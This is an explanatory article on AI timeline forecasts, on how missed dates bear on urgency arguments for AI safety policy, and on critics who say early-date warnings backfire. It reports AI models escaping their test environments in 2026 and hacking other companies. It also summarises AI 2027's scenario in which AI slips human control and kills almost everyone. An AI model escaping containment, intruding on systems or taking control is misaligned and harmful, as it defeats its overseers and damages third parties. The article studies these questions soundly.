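# AI timelines and the consequences of being wrong: what happens to arguments for urgency if transformative AI arrives later than predicted

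## What an AI timeline forecast says and what it means for one to be wrong

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. People have made such forecasts for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.

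In the 2020s, forecast dates moved much closer. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the middle estimate for human-level AI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave even odds that remote work would be fully automated by 2045. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses these two forecasts as examples of "short" and "long" timelines. Ten to twenty years, which now counts as a long timeline, counted as short before ChatGPT.

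Many arguments for acting quickly on the risks of AI rely on the shorter timelines in this range. As of December 2026, most of the forecast dates have not passed, so nobody can yet say that AI has arrived later than predicted. But we can work out what would follow if it did, which depends on what the forecasters claimed.

### What is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters differ on the details. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many make "most". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, uses a stricter test that requires the system to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

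Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. When Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016, he meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ord uses it for AI that could take over the world if its goals diverged from ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that threshold to serve as a deadline, because plans that produce results after it are likely to be seriously disrupted.

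The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which should come sooner. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Forecasters watch for it because AI companies do much of their research in code, and automating that work might make the later milestones arrive faster. The threshold is odd because no company is likely to face exactly that choice, and outsiders would have to guess which option it would take.

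The definition alone can move the forecast date by decades, judging by the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 published researchers gave in October 2023. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

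That gap of 69 years is hard to defend, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that beats people at all the tasks ought to be able to do all the jobs. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but in both questions respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference. They note that the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Those earlier questions may well have made their estimates later, which would explain part of the gap.

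Loose definitions also make it hard to establish that a forecast has failed. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below, but once they are inside it they cannot agree on when they entered. By early 2026, commentators had already argued in *Nature* that existing systems should count as AGI. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to give the phrase a checkable meaning before disputing the prediction. It put the chance at around 6% on that meaning, though a looser reading would have led to a higher estimate.

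### A date as a spread of probabilities

Once the milestone is fixed, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than naming one. F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. The median date is when F(t) reaches 0.5, so arrival is as likely before it as after. An 80% interval runs from the date when F(t) is 0.1 to the date when it is 0.9, leaving a 10% chance on either side. The modal year is the single most likely year of arrival, the one in which F(t) rises most.

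In AI timeline forecasts, the most likely year of arrival is usually earlier than the median year. Transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now, so the probability rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly.

In Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI, as Ord reported it in March 2026, these figures are far apart. The probability curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the probability by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms.

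A journalist could therefore write that Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2028, that he expects it in 2030, or that he cannot place it within a quarter of a century, and each report would have some basis in the same curve. Ord thinks much of the disagreement over timelines arises this way. People who stress the next few years often mean that early arrival is possible and would matter enormously, while those who stress the 2030s and 2040s often mean that later arrival is more probable. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, is compatible with both views. He thinks most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", so he would rather forecasters gave the whole spread.

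Any such curve goes out of date, and it also depends on how the forecaster was questioned. Within weeks of Ord's essay, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the AGI medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland about a year and a half earlier. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance of arrival within set numbers of years. Neither group had better information about AI, but for machines that can do every task, people naming years put the 50% chance 17 years out, and people naming probabilities put it 34 years out.

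### Scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known document in this debate, is mostly a story. It describes month by month how an imaginary American company automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, within about a year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

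A scenario follows one possible future, whereas a forecast weighs all of them. Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely will all come true only about 11% of the time. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. For instance, they gave the AI in the story one particular set of goals, while thinking it perhaps 10% or 20% likely that real systems would end up with those goals.

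Lifland also points to a subtler problem. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who picks the likeliest course for each month will always leave it out, even though the chance of at least one such event over five years is about 84%. The resulting story will probably be smoother than a real five-year period, and if the missing events are wars or financial crashes, its timeline will probably be too fast as well.

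The scenario uses 2027 because that year was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but 2027 was still roughly the team's modal year, and Lifland says that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction.

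The scenario was presented as "one of many possible futures", but its stated goal was also predictive accuracy. It is therefore fair to compare it with events, provided the comparison looks at how quickly and in what order things have happened. Whether superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 is a poor test. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its authors grade the scenario by pace and put actual progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

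### Three ways of being late

Suppose a forecaster predicts transformative AI by 2030, and 2030 passes without much upheaval. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: an ability exists, it is deployed in products and workplaces, and society begins to change measurably. A delay at any of these stages could explain the lack of upheaval.

The ability may arrive late, with no system able to do what the forecaster described, even inside the company best placed to build one. The ability may also exist on time but be deployed late, because regulators, costs or the developer's own caution keep the system out of general use. Or businesses may adopt the system on schedule, but productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states may change little for years.

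A technology's economic effects can come long after its adoption. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, which spreads through the internet (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch) and might help with its own deployment. But they see no contradiction between a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045.

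Ord describes a case that does not fit neatly into these stages. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he imagines an extraordinarily intelligent system that comes out of a data centre much like a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best applicant for an entry-level job but could not yet run Apple, because it would lack the experience, relationships and trust that the post requires. Ord guesses that it could take from six months to twenty years to progress to senior-level work, depending on the job. Anyone who defines AGI by raw intelligence would say that it had arrived and was slow to spread, but under Kokotajlo's definition, which requires parity with top experts, it might not have arrived.

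Which delay matters, in development or in deployment, depends on the risk. An AI system that can break into computer networks or help design a pathogen is dangerous from the day it exists, even if its maker never sells it, so slow deployment does little to reduce that danger. A labour ministry has more time, since it can watch employment figures and respond as they change.

### A forecast that missed and a forecast that was badly made

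A forecast date can also be missed because of something the forecast excluded. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues now state that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by governments slowing it down would not make the forecast wrong. They added this condition only in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says their supplementary material had previously implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none.

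A forecast can miss without being a mistake. Someone who gives an event a 27% chance should expect it not to happen nearly three times in four, so if 2028 ends without AGI, that will rule out the peak year of Kokotajlo's forecast but do little to discredit the rest. Even a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals should miss one time in five, and a careless guess may land on the right year by luck. Good forecasters are distinguished by their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things they call 70% likely should come true. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can build up a record of calibration from AGI dates alone.

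A forecast can also prove flawed before its predicted date arrives. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model behind *AI 2027*, and its median for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to a better treatment of how much AI speeds up AI research, and said this correction had shifted its views more than new evidence had. The old model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for errors he could not identify.

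Distinguishing misses from mistakes protects honest forecasters, but it can also protect bad ones. If a forecaster's interval extends past 2050, transformative AI could arrive at almost any time before mid-century without being late enough to fall outside it, and the forecaster can always defend a miss by saying "I only gave it 27%." Such a forecast can lose credit only gradually, as transformative AI fails to arrive in years to which rival forecasters had given less probability.

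Five questions, then, divide the people who argue about late arrival:

1. How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been so far, in both directions?
2. When a date passes without the event, what does that show about the forecast behind it?
3. Do the people who gave the warning lose credibility?
4. Does later arrival weaken the case for acting now?
5. Should laws and safety rules depend on expected arrival dates at all?

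## The case for urgency based on early arrival

People who think transformative AI may be only a few years away usually conclude that governments and companies should start preparing for it now. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a substantial probability that transformative AI will arrive within a few years.
2. Adequate preparation will take longer than that.
3. If transformative AI arrives before we are ready, the damage could be irreversible.
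4. There may be little warning, so we cannot count on having time to prepare once the danger is obvious.

Only the first premise contains a date. The second depends on that date because when AI arrives determines whether writing a law or securing a data centre takes too long, though it has little to do with how long those tasks take. The third and fourth concern what arrival would be like, and could be true whether it happened in 2028 or 2050.

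The argument can work even if early arrival is not the most likely outcome. Suppose preparation takes P years and is useless until finished. If we start today, the chance that AI arrives before we are ready is F(P), the probability that it arrives within P years. If we wait d years to start, the chance rises to F(P + d). On Kokotajlo's figures for each presidential term, preparations that would be complete when the current term ends in January 2029 have a 28% chance of being too late. Delaying them by four years would raise that chance to 63%.

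People who expect later dates can reach the same conclusion. Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's prediction for early 2027, but considered AI that powerful plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. It concluded that society is "massively underpreparing".

### Why preparation might come too late

*AI 2027* illustrates the other three premises in detail. In the part of the story that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the fictional company OpenBrain enters 2026 with the security of a typical tech firm of about 3,000 people. It is working on defences against the best criminal gangs but has hardly begun to defend against foreign governments. By February 2027 its newest model is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans, and the American government adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. China still steals the model before OpenBrain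 can put in place the defences it knows it needs.

The same part of the story shows why warning might be short. AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of progress in a week. At 100, a figure used to illustrate the idea, research that would have taken people five to ten years would take about 18 to 37 days. Outsiders would see little of this, because only OpenBrain's leaders, a small technical team, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies know what the newest model can do.

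Lifland told AXRP that humans in the story lose control around the end of 2027, and "at that point you're basically screwed," although the AI doesn't kill almost everyone until more than two years later. In 2028 and 2029 life goes on, and the economy booms as robots build factories that make more robots. Someone reading the news in 2029 might reasonably decide that the warnings had been a false alarm.

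A story can show how the premises might come true without showing that they are likely. AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, but from 2027 the account depends on how much AI accelerates AI research, and AI 2027 says events could move up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. Lifland's median for the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence is two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. He considers the slower cases less pressing "because we can do stuff about them later". The team therefore has reason to concentrate on fast cases both because it finds them plausible and because acting early makes the most difference in them.

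### Who gives early dates, and why

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument much of its present form in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* extrapolated from past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and urged AI companies and the American government to tighten security before then. *AI 2027*, published the following April by Kokotajlo and colleagues, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These executives see unreleased models before almost anyone else, but they also raise money from investors who welcome predictions that powerful AI is near.

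In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for such systems.

Anthropic's confidence is harder to establish. Redwood Research noticed that the company and Amodei sometimes wrote "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, and sometimes "could", which might mean something nearer 25%. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, used both at a congressional hearing in June 2025. According to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he first said that the technology "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", and later that "End of 2026 is when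 we expect truly transformative technology to arrive." A legislator who heard only the second statement would have heard a much firmer forecast. By March 2026, Ord was writing in Forethought's essay that Amodei thought genius-level AI "almost certain" within five years, a more confident claim about a longer period.

Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo chose 2027 because he thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and companies mainly needed to train them to do those too. Kokotajlo and others who predict early dates also expect AI to speed up its own development. Much of their disagreement with people who predict later dates is about how soon that effect becomes large.

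In late 2025, Redwood Research examined whether powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. It extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, and projected tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, well short of automating AI research. Arrival by early 2027 would require progress much faster than the trend, and Redwood Research expected a big acceleration only once AI was considerably more capable.

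### How the early dates reached policymakers

The AI Futures Project's scenario took the early date to a much larger audience. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, report that millions read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Lifland says it got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best 10% of cases. He also thinks the title made readers focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast, but he thinks many others took away the team's main message that AGI could come quickly.

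The 2027 date spread widely. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times by saying that, on his forecast, "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. Later that month Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

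Advocates also used the scenario to support proposals they already had. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* connected it with the group's call for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. Because the group had already recommended these audits to the Trump administration, and its founder, Thomas Larsen, was one of the scenario's authors, its enthusiasm is weak evidence that *AI 2027* changed anyone's mind about policy. The scenario made no proposals, and its authors described it as "not a recommendation or exhortation".

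Speakers at the House hearing in June 2025 gave dates in their warnings but rarely in their proposals. When Representative Darin LaHood asked about a moratorium on state AI laws, Clark answered that extremely powerful systems were about 18 months away and that a federal framework was necessary. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described the race to superintelligence as "humanity against time", but he also told the committee that we do not know when AGI might arrive. He asked for a classified programme to test whether AI systems could escape control or serve as weapons, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems looked imminent. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

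Congress could adopt any of these proposals without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Clark's date gave lawmakers a reason to act soon, and Beall gave another that didn't depend on a date. He argued that lax oversight of nuclear energy had led to an accident and then to regulation so heavy that the country lost access to nuclear power. He thought sensible AI rules now could prevent a similar overreaction.

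Early dates also affect how people plan careers and spend money. Lifland believes that *AI 2027* has drawn many newcomers into AI safety work. A five-year doctorate looks less attractive to someone who thinks AGI may arrive in 2030, and some people have ruled one out for that reason. The same expectation gives a foundation a reason to spend its money now instead of investing it, and a lobbyist a reason to concentrate on the current administration, which may be the one that makes the important decisions. The evidence for these shifts is mostly anecdotal, so their size is hard to judge.

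In 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety work. That date is a goal, and the team thinks superintelligence could arrive in the next few years unless governments delay it.

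### Policies that pay only if AI comes soon

If transformative AI could arrive before ordinary preparations are finished, starting them now may not be enough. Faster and more drastic measures begin to look necessary, but these are also the hardest to justify if transformative AI takes another twenty years to arrive.

Three months before the hearing, Clark (2025) wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* that he thought powerful AI was likely to arrive during the current presidential administration, but that he was "worried about making short-timeline-contingent policy bets". Until then he had advocated only what he called "no regret" actions, including independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at AI companies. These would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or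 2040, but he thought they would almost certainly be insufficient if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

Clark then listed stronger measures that people might regret if AI came later. Much stricter security would make theft and sabotage less likely, but it would also make researchers miserable and slow their work, and companies might eventually abandon it. Mandatory third-party testing before release would make development harder. It could also provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. Dramatic demonstrations of how people might misuse AI could get politicians' attention, but they might also give criminals ideas. If the misuse never happened, those who had warned of it could seem alarmist, and the public might ignore the next warning.

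The essay gives no rule for choosing between the two lists. In his opening statement to the House committee, Clark stayed close to the first. He asked for continued controls on chip exports, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies and more federal capacity to test AI models, but he did not ask Congress to make testing compulsory. He expected transformative AI within about 18 months, yet very little of what he requested would seem unwise if it arrived many years later. He may have limited his requests because he was uncertain about the date, or because Anthropic would have borne much of the cost of strict security and compulsory testing.

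Some items on the "no regret" list also depend on when AI arrives more than Clark's label implies. A chip factory begun in 2025 would probably not be producing chips by 2027. It might be a good investment for other reasons, but it would help prepare for AI only if AI came later than Clark expected.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

Public concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026 because of events that had already happened. During the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally had escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) adds that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated.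 In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, and his post had more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies drew still more attention to AI risk.

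Coxon wrote in his post that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted by PBS News Hour. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but used a longer period, estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out this difference and noted that Hubinger considers today's models low-risk. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2034 could accept Hubinger's estimate while rejecting Coxon's date.

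A given probability of extinction is more alarming the shorter the period it covers. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Those questions set no time limit, so an estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade is a considerably stronger claim.

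Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher long known for expecting gradual progress, gave the shortest time frame. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit to help reduce the risk.

Most of the reasons behind these warnings had nothing to do with dates. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon as arguing that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, also blamed commercial pressure, and added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods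 that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These would be reasons for concern even if superintelligence were twenty years away. A later date would help mainly by giving researchers more time to find better methods and governments more time to restrain the race.

The remedies people proposed were also largely independent of the forecasts. A means of shutting down a dangerous AI system, for example, would be as useful in 2040 as in 2027. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu repeated his call for federal law to require such a "kill switch", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Coxon called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested it might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules because he thought it was risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself.

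## The case that warnings tied to early dates do harm

Six months before Coxon resigned, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted critics to argue that warnings of imminent AGI make matters worse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus wrote that people who "screamed that AGI is nigh" had wanted to slow AI down but had only sped it up. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He was responding to a 2 March 2026 essay by Casey Mock, which *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes at length.

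Marcus thinks the danger is real. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot" of time. He objects to the early dates and the alarmed tone, which he thinks have enriched AI companies, tempted governments and drawn attention away from calmer predictions. He also expects that, because of them, people won't listen to those who gave the warnings when AGI does arrive.

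### Free publicity for the companies

Anyone who says a product could end civilisation within three years is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful and nearly ready. Investors may believe the claim about its power and ignore the danger. Their money then pays for larger models, and rival companies hurry to keep up. The early date matters to this argument because few investors would be excited by a product due in 2050.

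AI companies issue such warnings themselves. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes the companies look absurd, but it also shows that the advertising theory is incomplete, because Ford would sell fewer trucks after such an announcement. A warning helps sales only if customers take the danger as proof that the product is powerful.

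Marcus infers that this happened from the order of events, and does not identify any investment that a warning brought in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the resulting rush to develop AI made more people worry about extinction. A company with a popular product and several rivals already has enough reason to race without warnings about extinction.

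Anthropic's founding is better evidence for the critics. Mock traces the company to the overlapping Rationalist and Effective Altruist movements, which had spent years warning about advanced AI. If those warnings helped persuade its founders to start an AI company, they added a competitor to the race, whatever their effect on investors elsewhere.

Marcus also thought the publicity was false. In an unpublished draft from summer 2025, he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". LLMs still miscounted letters and made illegal chess moves. He could hardly find a domain where they acted without human intervention, and he credited them with "apprentice-level coding" in programming.

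Some of these doubts looked weaker by the following summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped and hacked other companies, which takes autonomy and considerable technical skill. His complaint about reliability holds up better, since a system can break into a company's network and still make elementary mistakes. But as the products become more capable, their makers have less need for exaggerated warnings to attract money.

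### Governments that want the technology

For years, Mock says, people worried about AI told Washington that whoever controls the technology controls the future. Mock compares this to showing a six-year-old a Happy Meal advertisement in every commercial break and then driving the child past a McDonald's. In Mock's account, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, "saw the ads for the toy" and wanted it.

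In Marcus's account, Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without humans in the loop. Hegseth rebuffed him and got OpenAI to sign a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus fears that armed forces will now rely on systems that often make mistakes, and that one mistake could escalate a war.

American officials had treated AGI as a prize. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons also help justify huge investments such as Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed.

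But much of this language comes from people who want America to build AGI first. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also cited the race with China when opposing particular rules, including some on using copyrighted material. An official who heard only these arguments, and no warnings about extinction, could still come to want AGI.

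The Trump administration gave economic reasons for wanting to win the AI race. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. NIPP (2026), a national security think tank, treats the speech as the turning point in the administration's policy. Three months after the speech, the Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". However, governments do not always give their real reasons in public, and earlier warnings, such as Aschenbrenner's, could still have influenced officials.

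AI companies had their own reasons to seek military work. A guest on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argued that they were running out of consumer products and that "government contracts are where it's at". Marcus himself says only that hype explains Hegseth's aggression "perhaps in part", and the evidence supports little more than that.

Mock also makes a more general criticism, which doesn't depend on what Hegseth had read. Mock says that people who warn about AI tend to assume officials will weigh a careful argument and respond sensibly, so they are unprepared for officials who act impulsively or in bad faith. Telling such officials that a decisive technology is two years away may well make them try to seize it, whereas they would have less reason to hurry if they believed it was thirty years away.

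### Attention to present harms

Marcus complains that "unrealistic melodrama" draws attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and non-consensual deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that had already urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The reasoning is that legislators have limited attention, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased algorithms. Mock cites SB 1047, the California safety bill, as a policy that put theoretical future harms ahead of existing ones.

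*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether this happens to public opinion. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

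Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if concern were a fixed quantity. They also rose by 0.12 points in the third, but that increase could have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

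One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. It did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants who had read about catastrophe still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

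These experiments make it unlikely that warnings simply distract individuals, but politics might work differently. Five headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage, and a legislature has to choose which bill to debate, while a survey participant can worry about everything at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unresolved. Hoes and Gilardi also compared different kinds of risk but did not test whether a near date distracts people more than a distant one.

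Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, used to make the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as saying that the argument has failed for political coalitions as well as for individuals. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners focused on extinction and those focused on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. He had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their results.

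Warnings of extinction may instead have moved too few people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their evidence includes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Ten months later Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, and Fortune (2026) took the response from Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as a sign that extinction had become an acceptable subject in mainstream politics. It is too early to tell whether that interest will last, or what it will displace.

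### A slower kind of change

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally with people who expect sudden change. Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, they published a rival view of the future, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies without escaping human control. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

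Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate the development of a new ability from its deployment and its effects on society. They argue that better AI models speed up only the first stage, because the others depend on customers, managers, regulators and real-world experience.

AlphaZero, a game-playing system, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development has taken more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, which has forced companies to expand in small steps.

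Another example is a tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't made the diagnosis yet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems like this to keep adoption slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

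"AI as Normal Technology" argues that headline figures exaggerate how much people use AI, even where errors do little harm. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025 the newsletter of the same name disputed the familiar statistic that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Many of those users were trying it out of curiosity, and a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million.

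Radiology shows that even heavy use of AI need not have the predicted effect on jobs. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon outperform them. Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's prediction, which Hinton has withdrawn.

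If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the arrival date of AGI matters much less than either side in the timelines debate thinks. They were puzzled when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025 won them new supporters, because their view never depended on AI progress stalling. By the same reasoning, neither a missed AGI date nor an early breakthrough would show whether their view is correct.

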